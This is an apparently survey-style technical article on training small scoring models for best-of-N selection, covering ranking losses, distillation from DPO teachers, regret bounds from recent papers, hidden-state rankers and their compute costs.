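*LiPO* trains the policy itself, with the policy's implicit reward as fᵢ in every formula, so the result is a language model that writes better answers, not a separate scorer. For each prompt, a language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers, and an explicit reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, compared every pair. An answer's label was its average probability of winning these comparisons.

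The researchers compared seven losses, including squared error, ListNet's loss and a LambdaRank-style loss, and recommended the last of these after their experiments. They criticised most existing tuning methods for ignoring label values. An order-only loss, for example, treats three answers labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as three labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

These losses can train a scalar student if the linear head's output replaces the policy's log-ratio in each formula. Only the ListNet labels also need to change. *LiPO* turns them into probabilities by dividing each label by their sum, which works because its labels lie between 0 and 1. Implicit rewards can be negative, so the same division would give answer D a probability of −0.4. ListNet's original formula avoids this by taking the exponential of each label before dividing, which keeps every probability positive.

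### When to keep the margins

Hard labels work better for human preferences than for a teacher's scores. If 73 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, a Bradley–Terry model trained on their 100 choices learns a gap of 1.0 from how often people disagree. A teacher's log-ratios are fixed for a given pair, so 100 hard labels based on them would all mark A as better. Unless the developer keeps the size of the gap, the student has to infer it from other pairs, if it can.

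The lost information matters most when a pool contains both near-ties and clear differences. Hard labels give the order of B and C, which the teacher barely separates, as much weight as the order of A and D. A small student may not have enough capacity to get both right. Soft labels, ListNet and squared error all reduce this problem, because misordering a near-tie adds little to the loss.

Margins help only if a larger gap means the teacher's ranking is more likely to be correct. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained teacher can grow very large through overfitting, and a few unusual tokens can add a large error to one answer's reward. Suppose answer C should have an implicit reward of 0.5 but receives 6.0. Standardising the rewards with this error included shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.92 to 0.39, so one bad label distorts the targets for every answer. Squared error then produces the largest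 gradient on answer C, whose target is the most wrong. With hard labels, the same error reverses two of the six pairs, and an even larger error would reverse no more.

Soft labels limit the damage in a similar way, since p can't exceed 1. Burges and colleagues noted in 2005 that RankNet's loss grows only linearly for badly wrong pairs, and they expected this to make it more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic loss. ListNet gives less protection. The faulty reward would give answer C a 97% chance of coming first, and the loss would mostly train the student to reproduce that mistake.

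A student trained with a ranking loss can also learn a different quantity from one trained with squared error. If two answers look the same to the student but have different rewards, squared error trains it to predict their average. Sargood and colleagues point out that a Plackett–Luce fit to rankings need not converge to this average, and that more data would not remove the difference. This is a reason to prefer squared error on differences when the student will steer generation and the teacher's margins are sound.

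The human comparisons collected to test the teacher can also show whether its margins contain useful information. The developer sorts the 400 or so pairs by the size of the teacher's margin, divides them into four groups and calculates the teacher's accuracy in each. If accuracy rises clearly from the smallest margins to the largest, the margins are informative. If it is about the same in every group, replacing the margins with hard labels discards no useful information.

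When the margins are useful, the same pairs can set their scale. One fits a single number T so that σ((rᵢ − rⱼ)/T) best predicts the human choices, and uses these probabilities as soft labels. This also removes the need to know β. If people chose the response the teacher scored higher only 62% of the time at a gap of 1.0, T would be about 2, and the label for A over B would fall from 0.73 to 0.62.

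For near-ties, the developer can set p to 0.5 or leave the pair out. The choice may not matter much. In a test on artificial data with 5,000 training examples, RankNet ordered 69.0% of pairs correctly when trained without tied pairs and 68.8% when trained with them.

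## Which ranking loss to choose

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, which suggests training the student on order too. Theory gives this some support, but the guarantees are too weak to settle the question for a realistic scorer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly found small, inconsistent differences between losses.

### Measuring a scorer by how it orders answers

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to judging a scorer by its squared error. Doubling every score changes the squared error, as it did for the doubled copy of the teacher, but doesn't change which answer best-of-N returns.

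They propose a pairwise win-rate error instead. Take two independent answers from the base model and ask whether the scorer and the true reward agree on which is better:

ε = average of |w_f(y,y′) − w_r(y,y′)|

Here w_f(y,y′) is 1 if the scorer f ranks y above y′, 0 if it ranks y below y′, and ½ for a tie. The true reward r defines w_r the same way. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect ε.

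Sriraman and Block also measure the result by comparisons. A selector's win rate is the probability that its answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. They compare this with the win rate of some better language model, the comparator, and call the shortfall regret. For best-of-N, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

N·ε·log(1/ε) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε)

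The first term accounts for scoring errors. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as probable as the base model does, so a rare scoring error can become up to N times as common among selected answers. The second term accounts for drawing too few answers. E_M adds up the amounts by which the comparator's probabilities exceed M times the base model's. If the comparator produces only the best 1% of the base model's answers, each with 100 times its base-model probability, E_M is 1 − M/100 and reaches zero at M = 100.

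Raising N increases the first term and reduces the second, so some intermediate N is best. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that only samples from the base model and scores the samples can guarantee regret much below the minimum of M·ε + E_M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so they call it optimal for win rate.

Quality can still fall when N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers, keeping the top N/M by score, and returning one of those at random. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, the user would receive a random answer from the top 100. The bound on regret becomes E_M + M·ε + 1/N, again up to a constant, so extra samples can no longer worsen the bound. The developer still has to tune M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method wherever a developer can tune N.

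### Why an earlier analysis found best-of-N suboptimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured the scorer by its root-mean-square error e on the base model's answers, and the result by the average true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring logarithms, their bound on the regret of best-of-N is roughly

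C/N + √N·e

C measures how well the base model covers the comparator's answers. It is the ratio of the comparator's probability to the base model's, averaged over the comparator's answers.

The second term comes from errors that are rare but large. Suppose e is 0.1 and the whole error falls on 1% of answers, each scored 1.0 too high. Best-of-100 draws at least one of these answers 63% of the time, and may return one even if it is worthless.

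With the best choice of N, the regret of best-of-N shrinks in proportion to e^(2/3), while the best achievable rate is proportional to e. Making the scorer eight times as accurate therefore cuts the guaranteed bound on best-of-N's regret by a factor of four instead of eight. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot avoid this slower rate in the worst case. Best-of-N reaches the faster rate if the comparator never makes any answer vastly more probable than the base model does.

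Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the faster rate in general. It gives each answer a weight of max(0, f − t)/c, where f is the answer's score and c sets the degree of caution. It chooses the threshold t so that the weights average 1, then samples an answer in proportion to its weight. If c is 1 and the base model writes answers A to D equally often, the teacher's rewards give them probabilities of 54%, 29%, 17% and 0%. Doubling the rewards keeps the answers in the same order but changes the probabilities to 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%. The method therefore needs a student that has learned the margins between the answers' rewards, whereas choosing at random from the top N/M needs only their order.

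In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of best-of-N rose at first and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains. Sriraman and Block reply that in most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with the best choice of N either did better than InferenceTimePessimism or matched it with fewer samples.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they concern different errors and different goals. Suppose one base-model answer in 1,000 is brilliant, with a true reward of 100, and all the others have rewards between 0 and 1. The scorer ranks the ordinary answers correctly but scores brilliant ones as if they were ordinary. A comparator that outputs only brilliant answers has an average reward of 100 and a win rate of 99.95%. A selector that returns the best ordinary answer has a reward of 1 and a win rate of 99.9%, so it loses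 nearly all the reward but almost none of the win rate. The scorer's pairwise error is only about 0.001, but its mean squared error is about 10.

Sriraman and Block explain that the hard cases in the earlier proof rely on rare answers of this kind, which barely affect win rate. They also prove that a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about average reward when rewards have no upper limit. A small squared error doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error either. If one answer in ten is excellent and the rest are almost tied, a scorer with a tiny squared error can still have a pairwise error of at least 0.20, because small mistakes reorder the near-ties.

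Win rate is the more natural goal for a chatbot whose developers want people to prefer its answers. Average reward is better where a rare very bad or very good answer matters more than being slightly better most of the time. When answers are either right or wrong, the two goals are the same, and tuned best-of-N is optimal in both analyses.

### What the theory leaves open about losses

The goal is a small pairwise error, but neither paper tests which training loss achieves it best. Pairwise error also doesn't distinguish the two students in the worked example. If the base model writes the four answers equally often, both students have a pairwise error of 0.125 against the teacher, but only student B returns the best of the four. The factor N in the bound accounts for the worst case, where all the mistakes are at the top of the list.

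The guarantees are also loose for realistic teachers. The student's errors can add to the teacher's. If the teacher misorders 30% of pairs and the student disagrees with the teacher on 10%, the student misorders between 20% and 40%. At an error of 0.3, the first term of the win-rate bound exceeds 1 when N is 3, even with a constant of 1. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound is then uninformative, though best-of-N may still work well with such a scorer.

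Sriraman and Block also argue against squared error on the grounds that people usually supply comparisons, not numerical rewards. That matters less here, because the teacher supplies a number for every answer. Those numbers may be wrong, but a student can still be trained to match them directly.

### Six losses on nine datasets

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) provides the broadest direct comparison of losses. A frozen language model with 7 billion parameters generated 64 answers to each prompt, and a network with 2.8 million parameters had to select the one closest to what a particular user would write. The network took the language model's hidden states as input. Only the loss changed between training runs.

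The training target was ROUGE-L, not a log-ratio. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the text the user wrote. The table gives the average ROUGE-L of the selected answers, with three datasets in each column.

| Loss | Headlines, titles and tweets | Long answers to questions | Explanations of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.322 | 0.151 | 0.209 |
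| Bradley–Terry, sampled pairs | 0.322 | 0.152 | 0.210 |
| RankNet, all pairs | 0.322 | 0.152 | 0.210 |
| ListNet | 0.318 | 0.150 | 0.210 |
| ListMLE | 0.322 | 0.153 | 0.210 |
| LambdaRank | 0.315 | 0.151 | 0.209 |

No loss was best on every dataset. Squared error was best on news headlines, ListMLE on three datasets, one of the two pairwise losses on four, and ListNet on one. The gap between the best and worst loss was never more than 0.012. The small network beat the best of four public reward models by 0.010 to 0.048, so training on suitable answers probably mattered more than the choice of loss.

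LambdaRank never came first and had the lowest average over the nine datasets. This is surprising, because extra weight on the top places should help most when choosing the best of 64 after training on pools of 64. It also differs from *LiPO*, which recommended a LambdaRank-style loss for tuning a policy. A possible explanation is that the weights concentrate training on a few pairs, so the network learns less from the rest of the pool.

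Each result in the comparison comes from a single training run, and the three question-answering datasets had only 77 to 108 test prompts, so many of the small differences could be due to chance. The researchers also trained ListNet and LambdaRank on the order of the answers without their ROUGE-L values, so they didn't test the version of ListNet that learns the teacher's margins.

Ma and colleagues prefer pointwise squared error for three reasons. Their targets are cardinal, so the sizes of the gaps between them carry information that pairwise and listwise losses would discard. Guided decoding and large pools need scores on a common scale, which pairwise training does not ensure. The compute it requires also grows linearly with pool size rather than quadratically.

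These reasons are weaker than they look. Soft pairwise labels and squared error on differences both keep the gaps between scores. Ma and colleagues standardise their targets within each pool, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average answer to that prompt, not an absolute level of quality. Pairwise losses add little computation as long as the program scores each answer only once. The remaining reason to use squared error is that it is simple and worked about as well as anything else.

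Squared error may do less well on log-ratios than on ROUGE-L, because ROUGE-L can't exceed 1, while an overfitted DPO teacher can produce extreme log-ratios. Comparing six losses on log-ratio labels would test this directly, and the networks are small enough that it would take little compute.

### Rankers that see the whole pool

*Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared a pointwise ranker with a listwise one on pools of ten answers. The pointwise ranker scores each answer separately, while the listwise ranker takes in all ten at once, so an answer's score can depend on the others. For mathematics, programming and function calling (writing correct commands for other software), the labels marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The pointwise ranker learned to classify each answer, and the listwise ranker learned to put its probability on the correct ones.

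Across these tasks and a chat benchmark, the paper reports 13 comparisons using several base models. The listwise ranker scored higher in seven and the pointwise ranker in six, and 11 of the gaps were under one percentage point. With Llama 3.1 8B, the listwise ranker scored 46.3% on mathematics and the pointwise ranker 45.8%, but on programming the listwise ranker scored 54.5% and the pointwise ranker 55.1%. The programming test had 500 problems, so that gap is three problems.

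The largest gap was on the chat benchmark, where the listwise ranker had a win rate of 30.7% and the pointwise ranker 27.1%. Another language model had labelled the answers there with scores from 0 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues specify squared error for both rankers when labels are numerical. The gap therefore came from something other than the loss, perhaps because the listwise ranker scores each answer alongside the others. This makes a listwise ranker awkward to use for steering, because it has no fixed score for a single answer.

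### When fitting differences helps

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like copying a teacher. It compares squared error on scores with squared error on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Both losses preserve margins, so the comparison isolates the effect of removing each prompt's shared offset.

The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to sample 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the answers with each of three public reward models. They then trained linear heads on frozen hidden states to predict these scores, using 800 prompts for training and 200 for testing. With at least 64 labelled answers per training prompt, fitting differences significantly improved selection for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

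Their theory explains why the result depends on the data. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part the student can learn and an offset that depends only on the prompt. With ordinary squared error, the student is also trained to fit the offset, which can distort the part that matters for ranking. Taking differences between answers to the same prompt removes the offset, but it also discards information when the answers in a pool are nearly all alike.

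A simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers to each illustrated the second effect. In one setting, only 2% of answers were of the less common kind for their prompt, so about 15% of the pools of eight contained any informative comparison. Fitting the scores themselves worked better than fitting differences when there was no offset, but worse once the offset was large enough.

Log-ratios also have this kind of offset, but standardising the labels within each pool removes it from the targets. Fitting differences may therefore help less than it did in this experiment, but it could still help because the student's own scores can contain an offset.

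### Binary and ordinal labels

Some evidence favours pairwise training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares pointwise and pairwise losses for training *process reward models*, which score individual steps of a solution, on correct and incorrect steps. The false-positive rate was 67.3% with the pointwise loss and 61.8% with the pairwise one. The pairwise method also presented easy pairs before hard ones, which may account for part of the improvement.

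Lee and colleagues cite similar gains from pairwise training in mathematical reasoning and in judging speech quality. They also cite older studies on Atari games and ranking in which neither approach was consistently better. In *Generate-then-Rank*, Lei and Liang (2026) required a larger margin for pairs with a larger quality gap. Their method scored 0.736 and DPO scored 0.735 on 68 test items, but the training settings differed and the gap is too small to favour either method.

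Ordinal labels, such as "bad", "normal" and "good", have an order but no fixed spacing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a model that predicts a probability for each of several ratings instead of a single score. The probability that one answer beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. If answer A has a 60% chance of rating 3 and a 40% chance of rating 2, and answer B has a 50% chance of rating 2 and a 50% chance of rating 1, then A beats B with probability 0.6 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.8. Training raises this probability for the answer that people preferred in each pair.

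Quality labels can also tie the ratings to an absolute scale, by training the model to rate good answers in the upper part of the range and bad ones in the lower part. This improved average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points across four model sizes. On RewardBench, which the paper leaves out of that average because of known contamination, accuracy fell at every size, by 0.2 points for the largest model and by 1.6 to 2.4 points for the others. An absolute scale therefore need not reduce ranking accuracy much, but it requires labels that a log-ratio teacher can't supply.

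These comparisons do not support the general claim that ranking losses are better. There is better support for the narrower claim that a student that will rank answers to one prompt should not have to learn how prompts differ from one another.

### Choosing for a particular teacher and use

If the teacher's rankings are more often correct when its margins are larger, squared error on reward differences is a reasonable default. For best-of-N with pools of about 16 responses, squared error on standardised rewards will probably do nearly as well.

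If the targets are only ordinal, the pairwise logistic loss over all pairs is safer than squared error, which would treat the gap between ratings of 1 and 2 as equal to the gap between 2 and 3. The logistic loss can also use human comparisons in the same training run, which is convenient for a developer who trusts the teacher on code but uses human labels for chat. ListMLE did as well in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but it needs a strict order, so it is less suited to ratings with many ties.

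If the teacher is noisy, the best loss depends on the type of noise. Soft pairwise labels or squared error on differences suit small random errors, which mainly reorder near-ties. If errors are occasionally huge, it is better to cap the log-ratios before standardising or to switch to pairwise labels. Hard labels are enough if the teacher's margins carry no information. This advice is based on the arithmetic of the losses, because none of the language-model experiments above deliberately varied the teacher's noise.

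With only two to four answers per prompt, the standard deviation for each prompt is unreliable, so it is better to divide by one standard deviation for the whole dataset. With 64 or more answers per prompt, the results of Lee and colleagues favour fitting differences. Extra weight on the top of the list is worth trying if the student orders the pool well but often misses the best answer. The LambdaRank results are a reason to test it against a plain loss first.

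Best-of-N, chunk-level selection and token-level guidance never compare answers to different prompts. But token-level guidance uses the same strength λ everywhere, so a gap of 1 should mean the same thing on every prompt. That is a reason to keep the margins and not divide by each pool's standard deviation. A rule such as "stop sampling once an answer scores above 2" needs an absolute scale. Log-ratios can't provide one under any loss, so the developer would have to add verifier results or quality labels.

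When two losses seem equally suitable, the developer can train a value model with each, using several random seeds, and compare the answers the models select from N candidates, with N set to the value planned for deployment. If the results differ less between losses than between seeds, the simpler loss is good enough.

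## How large the scoring model must be, and what it costs to run

The compute needed to run a scorer depends on its size and input, not on the loss used to train it. A scorer that takes text as input must run a language model over every token of every answer. A small network can instead use the hidden states that the base model computed while generating the answers. In published experiments, such networks came close to reward models thousands of times their size, and sometimes matched them, but none of these networks was trained on an implicit reward.

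### Counting operations

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Each token also requires some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this adds only about 1% when a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) processes a 500-token answer.

Suppose a 7B base model writes 16 answers of 500 tokens each, or 8,000 tokens in all. One pass of a 7B model over these answers, ignoring the prompt, takes 2 × 7 billion × 8,000 operations, or about 1.1×10¹⁴, which is about as many as generating them took. A ranker with 5 million parameters that runs once per answer needs 2 × 5 million × 16 operations, or about 1.6×10⁸.

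| Scorer | Operations | Relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio from two 7B models | 2.2×10¹⁴ | 200% |
| Log-ratio when the reference model wrote the answers | 1.1×10¹⁴ | 100% |
| Explicit reward model, 7B | 1.1×10¹⁴ | 100% |
| Language model with a scalar head, 0.6B | 9.6×10¹² | 9% |
| Network on hidden states, 5 million | 1.6×10⁸ | 0.0001% |

If the base model is also the teacher's reference model, computing the log-ratio takes one extra pass instead of two, because the base model already computed every token's probability during generation. The sampler has to record these probabilities before it applies the temperature or discards unlikely tokens, since both steps change them. The log-ratio then takes no more compute than a full-size explicit reward model and needs no further training. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) scores answers this way, using a log-ratio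 trained on labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and reports better results than its baselines on competition mathematics.

Replacing the log-ratio with a 0.6B student removes most of the compute that scoring adds. Replacing the student with a tiny ranker saves at most another 9% of the compute used for generation, which may not justify the extra engineering. The ranker can save more when the prompt is long. With a 2,000-token prompt, a text-reading scorer that rereads the prompt for each answer processes five times as many tokens as it would for the answers alone. If it processes the prompt once and reuses the result, it processes only a quarter more. A ranker on hidden states avoids this extra processing because the base model has already processed the prompt.

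A student also requires computation upfront. Generating 10,000 pools of this size and labelling them with two 7B models takes 3.4×10¹⁸ operations. Training a 0.6B student on them once adds about 0.3×10¹⁸, because a training step takes roughly three times as many operations as a forward pass. The student then saves 2.1×10¹⁴ operations per question, so it makes up for the upfront computation after about 17,000 questions, or about 25,000 if one of the log-ratio passes requires no extra computation.

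### Rankers with under half a million parameters

Zhang and colleagues built rankers with 190,000 to 360,000 parameters. The pointwise version takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of each answer. It compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers, passes them through a small network block, and scores each answer by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the compression step accounts for about 260,000 of the ranker's 280,000 parameters. The listwise version uses a Transformer block to compare the ten candidate answers.

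The hidden states come from a layer about 60% of the way up the base model. On competition mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, the pointwise ranker reached 45.8% accuracy with this layer, 40.6% with one near the bottom and 44.0% with the top layer. Zhang and colleagues explain that the top layers specialise in predicting the next token and carry less general information about the text. Making the ranker larger helped much less than choosing a good layer. Using four network blocks instead of one raised accuracy to 46.3%, and removing the compression step raised it to 46.0% but increased the ranker to 128 million parameters.

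For comparison, the researchers trained two text-reading reward models on each task, using labels that recorded whether each answer was correct. One started from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and has 137 million parameters. The other started from the base model and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each scorer chose from ten answers.

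| Base model and task | Pointwise ranker | Full-size reward model | GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 45.8 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 55.1 | 52.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calling | 30.4 | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 75.2 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, programming | 62.7 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, function calling | 70.4 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
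| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 81.3 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, programming | 74.6 | 75.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, function calling | 72.4 | 73.6 | 68.8 |

The ranker did better than the full-size reward model in five of the nine comparisons, and the two were never more than 2.4 points apart. On mathematics, the full-size model's accuracy ranged from 41.2% to 45.1% depending on the training settings, while the listwise ranker's stayed between 45.7% and 46.3%. But all the scorers were trained on at most 1,000 problems per task, which favours a small network, and a full-size model with far more data might do better.

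The gain over taking a single answer is also smaller than it first appears, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which produces varied answers that often contain mistakes. With Llama, the first sampled answer was right on only 25.1% of the mathematics problems, while beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers and involves no randomness, solved 40.3%.

The ranker did less well on chat. With the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the full-size reward model had a win rate of 31.6%, about one percentage point above the listwise ranker, and the pointwise ranker only matched the GPT-2 reward model. The paper also reports chat results for a Qwen model, but five of those six numbers are identical to the Llama results on mathematics. This looks like a copying error, so the Qwen chat results are best ignored.

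Training a ranker takes little compute once the hidden states are available. For programming, the pointwise ranker trained in 71 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the full-size reward model took 24 minutes on an A100 GPU. A listwise ranker trained only on mathematics scored 51.2% on programming, compared with 54.5% for one trained on programming.

### From 1 million to 30 million parameters

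Ma and colleagues' networks take three hidden states from the top layer of a 7B Qwen2.5 model, one each for the question, the user's profile and the answer. The profile contains a summary of the user or examples of their past writing. The three states are joined into a list of 10,752 numbers, and a few ordinary network layers compute the score from it.

Ma and colleagues trained versions of the scoring model with 1, 2.8, 12 and 30 million parameters to predict ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with what the user actually wrote. With 64 candidates, the average ROUGE-L of the selected answers differed by at most 0.006 between sizes on any dataset, and no size was consistently best. They attribute this to the base model having already interpreted the text.

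The four public reward models that their ranker beat have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues measured the headroom, which is the gap between a single answer and the best of the 64. The best public model captured at most 23% of it, and none on the three question-answering datasets. But these models were trained to judge general quality, and the test measured similarity to one person's writing, so the result mostly shows that training on the right target matters.

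A fairer comparison used one of the four, an 8B Skywork model, after fine-tuning it on the same pools with a similar loss. The fine-tuned model beat the 30-million-parameter ranker on every dataset, by 0.004 to 0.026. The ranker achieved 45% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's improvement over a single answer. This comparison may still favor the ranker, because the Skywork model trained on only eight answers per prompt, while the ranker trained on all 64.

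The two papers therefore disagree on whether a full-size model is better. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues updated all the weights of their large model, while Zhang and colleagues used LoRA. Another is that Ma and colleagues took hidden states from the top layer, which gave worse results than a middle layer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Ma and colleagues' ranker might improve with a different layer.

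### Measured time and memory

Ma and colleagues timed each step for one question with 64 short answers on a single RTX A6000 GPU.

| Step | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 0.65 s | about 40 GiB |
| Computing hidden states in a separate pass | 0.13 s | 25–39 GiB |
| Scoring with the 2.8-million-parameter ranker | 0.0001 s | 0.93 GiB |
| Scoring with a public reward model, average of four | 2.38 s | 20.6 GiB |

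Scoring with the ranker was about 24,000 times as fast as scoring with a reward model. That figure assumes the hidden states have been saved from generation, but the researchers' program recomputed them. With the recomputation included, selection was 18 times as fast.

Even the factor of 18 partly reflects the software. Computing hidden states means running a 7B model over the answers, which should take nearly as many operations as running an 8B reward model over the same text. But the hidden-state pass used vLLM, a fast program for serving language models, while the reward models ran on a slower library. The reward models also had to process the prompt with every answer, which adds proportionally more work when the answer is only a headline. For long answers, generation took about 11 seconds per question, so the choice of scorer would have made a smaller difference to the total time.

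The paper's description suggests that the separate pass processes each answer without the prompt. Hidden states saved during generation depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so they would differ from those the separate pass produces. A developer who switches from one source to the other should retrain the ranker.

### Steering only where the base model is uncertain

Best-of-64 requires 64 complete answers, and Ma and colleagues also tried using their ranker to improve a single one. At each step, their method first measures the base model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities p:

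H = −Σ_v p(v)·log p(v)

An entropy of 1 is about as uncertain as an even choice between 2.7 tokens. If H is 1 or less, the method takes the most probable token. If H is higher, it calculates the gradient g of the ranker's score with respect to the current hidden state, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. It then adjusts the logits ℓ, the raw token scores that the base model turns into probabilities:

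ℓ′ = ℓ + α·W·g, where α = 5·(H − 1)/7, limited to between 0 and 5

W is the base model's output matrix, with one row of weights per token. Multiplying it by g gives a bonus to tokens whose rows point toward a higher score. The bonus grows with uncertainty, as α rises from 0.7 when H is 2 to 5 when H is 8. The method does not adjust the first three tokens, and then picks the token with the highest adjusted logit at every step. It intervened on 4% to 39% of steps, depending on the dataset.

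On seven of the nine datasets, the resulting answer was about as good as the best of one to four sampled answers. It beat the best of 64 on rephrasing tweets (ROUGE-L of 0.426 vs. 0.412) and did worse than a single sampled answer on news headlines (0.136 vs. 0.144).

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the ranker, because there is no comparison with the same decoding without steering. The steered answers always used the most probable token when the base model was confident, but the answers in the pools came from random sampling at a temperature of 1. Choosing the most probable token can itself bring an answer closer to a reference text. The researchers also raised the entropy threshold from 1 to 4, which makes interventions much rarer. Scores rose on four datasets and fell on five, by no more than 0.005. If the ranker produced most of the gain, switching it off at most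 steps should have lowered scores more consistently.

The ranker was also trained only on finished answers, so its gradient halfway through a sentence may not predict the quality of the final answer well.

### Why hidden states allow such small networks

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) separates the effect of the scoring model's input from the effect of its size. Li and Zhu trained small networks on correctness labels to choose among eight answers to grade-school mathematics problems. A network with 2.6 million parameters, trained from scratch with only the text as input, chose a correct answer 82.2% of the time. Its probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one was 0.52, barely better than chance. A network with 2.1 million parameters that took the base model's last hidden state as input chose a correct answer 86.1% of the time, and its ranking probability was 0.69. Adding the text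 to the hidden states didn't help. A few thousand answers are too few to teach a small network to understand mathematical text, but enough to teach it which hidden states tend to accompany correct answers.

The main model takes as input one hidden state from the end of each reasoning step. It matched or beat a 55-million-parameter scorer that reads text in 15 of 16 combinations of base model and benchmark. It nearly matched a specialised 7B reward model on grade-school problems, but the 7B model did better on harder ones, especially those from AIME, a competition for strong school students.

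For models that reason at length before answering, Li and Zhu got better results by leaving out the hidden states from the reasoning. With a 4B Qwen3 model, this raised the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one from 0.67 to 0.88. They suggest that these hidden states may reflect mistakes the model later corrects.

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scorer called SWIFT with at most 0.3 million parameters. SWIFT computes a score and a weight for each token, both as linear functions of the hidden states from all layers, and returns the weighted average of the scores. Here too, the training labels recorded correctness. On competition mathematics, SWIFT's selections averaged 57.5% correct, against 52.9% for the best of six public reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter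 model fine-tuned on the same kind of data averaged 51.1%.

SWIFT's design might suit an implicit reward better than a ranker that uses only the last token, though nobody has published a test of this. A log-ratio is a sum over hundreds of tokens, and the last hidden state may not contain enough information to recover it. A scorer that assigns a number to each token can average those numbers to represent the log-ratio per token, or add them to represent the total. For the 16 answers above, SWIFT would need about 4×10⁹ operations, which is still negligible.

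### Text-reading scorers improve with size

A small language model with a scalar head has to interpret the text on its own, so its size matters more. The best evidence is from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained explicit reward models of different sizes on the same 26 million preference pairs. The table shows the results for the models based on Qwen3. In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

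| Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Best-of-N test | Factual accuracy | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70.9 | 68.8 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| 1.7B | 75.2 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 59.7 |
| 4B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| 8B | 79.3 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 70.1 |

The 0.6B model is much worse at detecting factual errors, and style affects its scores much more. Going from 0.6B to 1.7B improves the average more than any later increase in size. Still, good data can make up for a large difference in size. The 1.7B model had a higher average than the best earlier 70B reward model, which scored 73.8.

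*CodeScaler* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explicit reward models that judge programs. Choosing from eight programs gave an average score of 38.2 with the 1.7B model, 39.8 with the 4B model and 44.2 with the 8B model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models as judges to train a policy. The judges that answered without reasoning first kept improving up to 14B, although the policy was only 4B. Training a policy may require a more capable scorer than choosing among a few answers does.

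### When a separate small language model is better

A ranker on hidden states works only with the base model it was trained on. Another model's hidden states may have a different length, and even if the length matches, the numbers mean something else. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SWIFT needs separate training for each language model, but note that this training takes little compute. Sampling and labelling new pools from the new model usually takes more. A text-reading student may also need new pools if the new model's answers are very different, but it can score those answers straight away.

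Access to hidden states is the other main restriction. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of SWIFT on logits alone, and its average on competition mathematics fell from 57.5% to 52.8%. Developers who run the base model themselves now have easier access to hidden states. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025 that vLLM did not fully support saving them, but vLLM's documentation page *extract hidden states* now explains how to save them from chosen layers. States saved from the last layer lack the final normalisation step, so the ranker must also be trained on states without it.

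A separate small language model is therefore the better choice when the base model is only available as a service, when one scorer must serve several base models, or when the base model changes often. It may also be better when the teacher's preferences depend on something the base model doesn't represent well, such as specialist knowledge that the teacher gained in tuning. With a 7B base model, a 1.7B student adds about 24% to the compute needed for generation, which is worthwhile because a 0.6B student would be less accurate.

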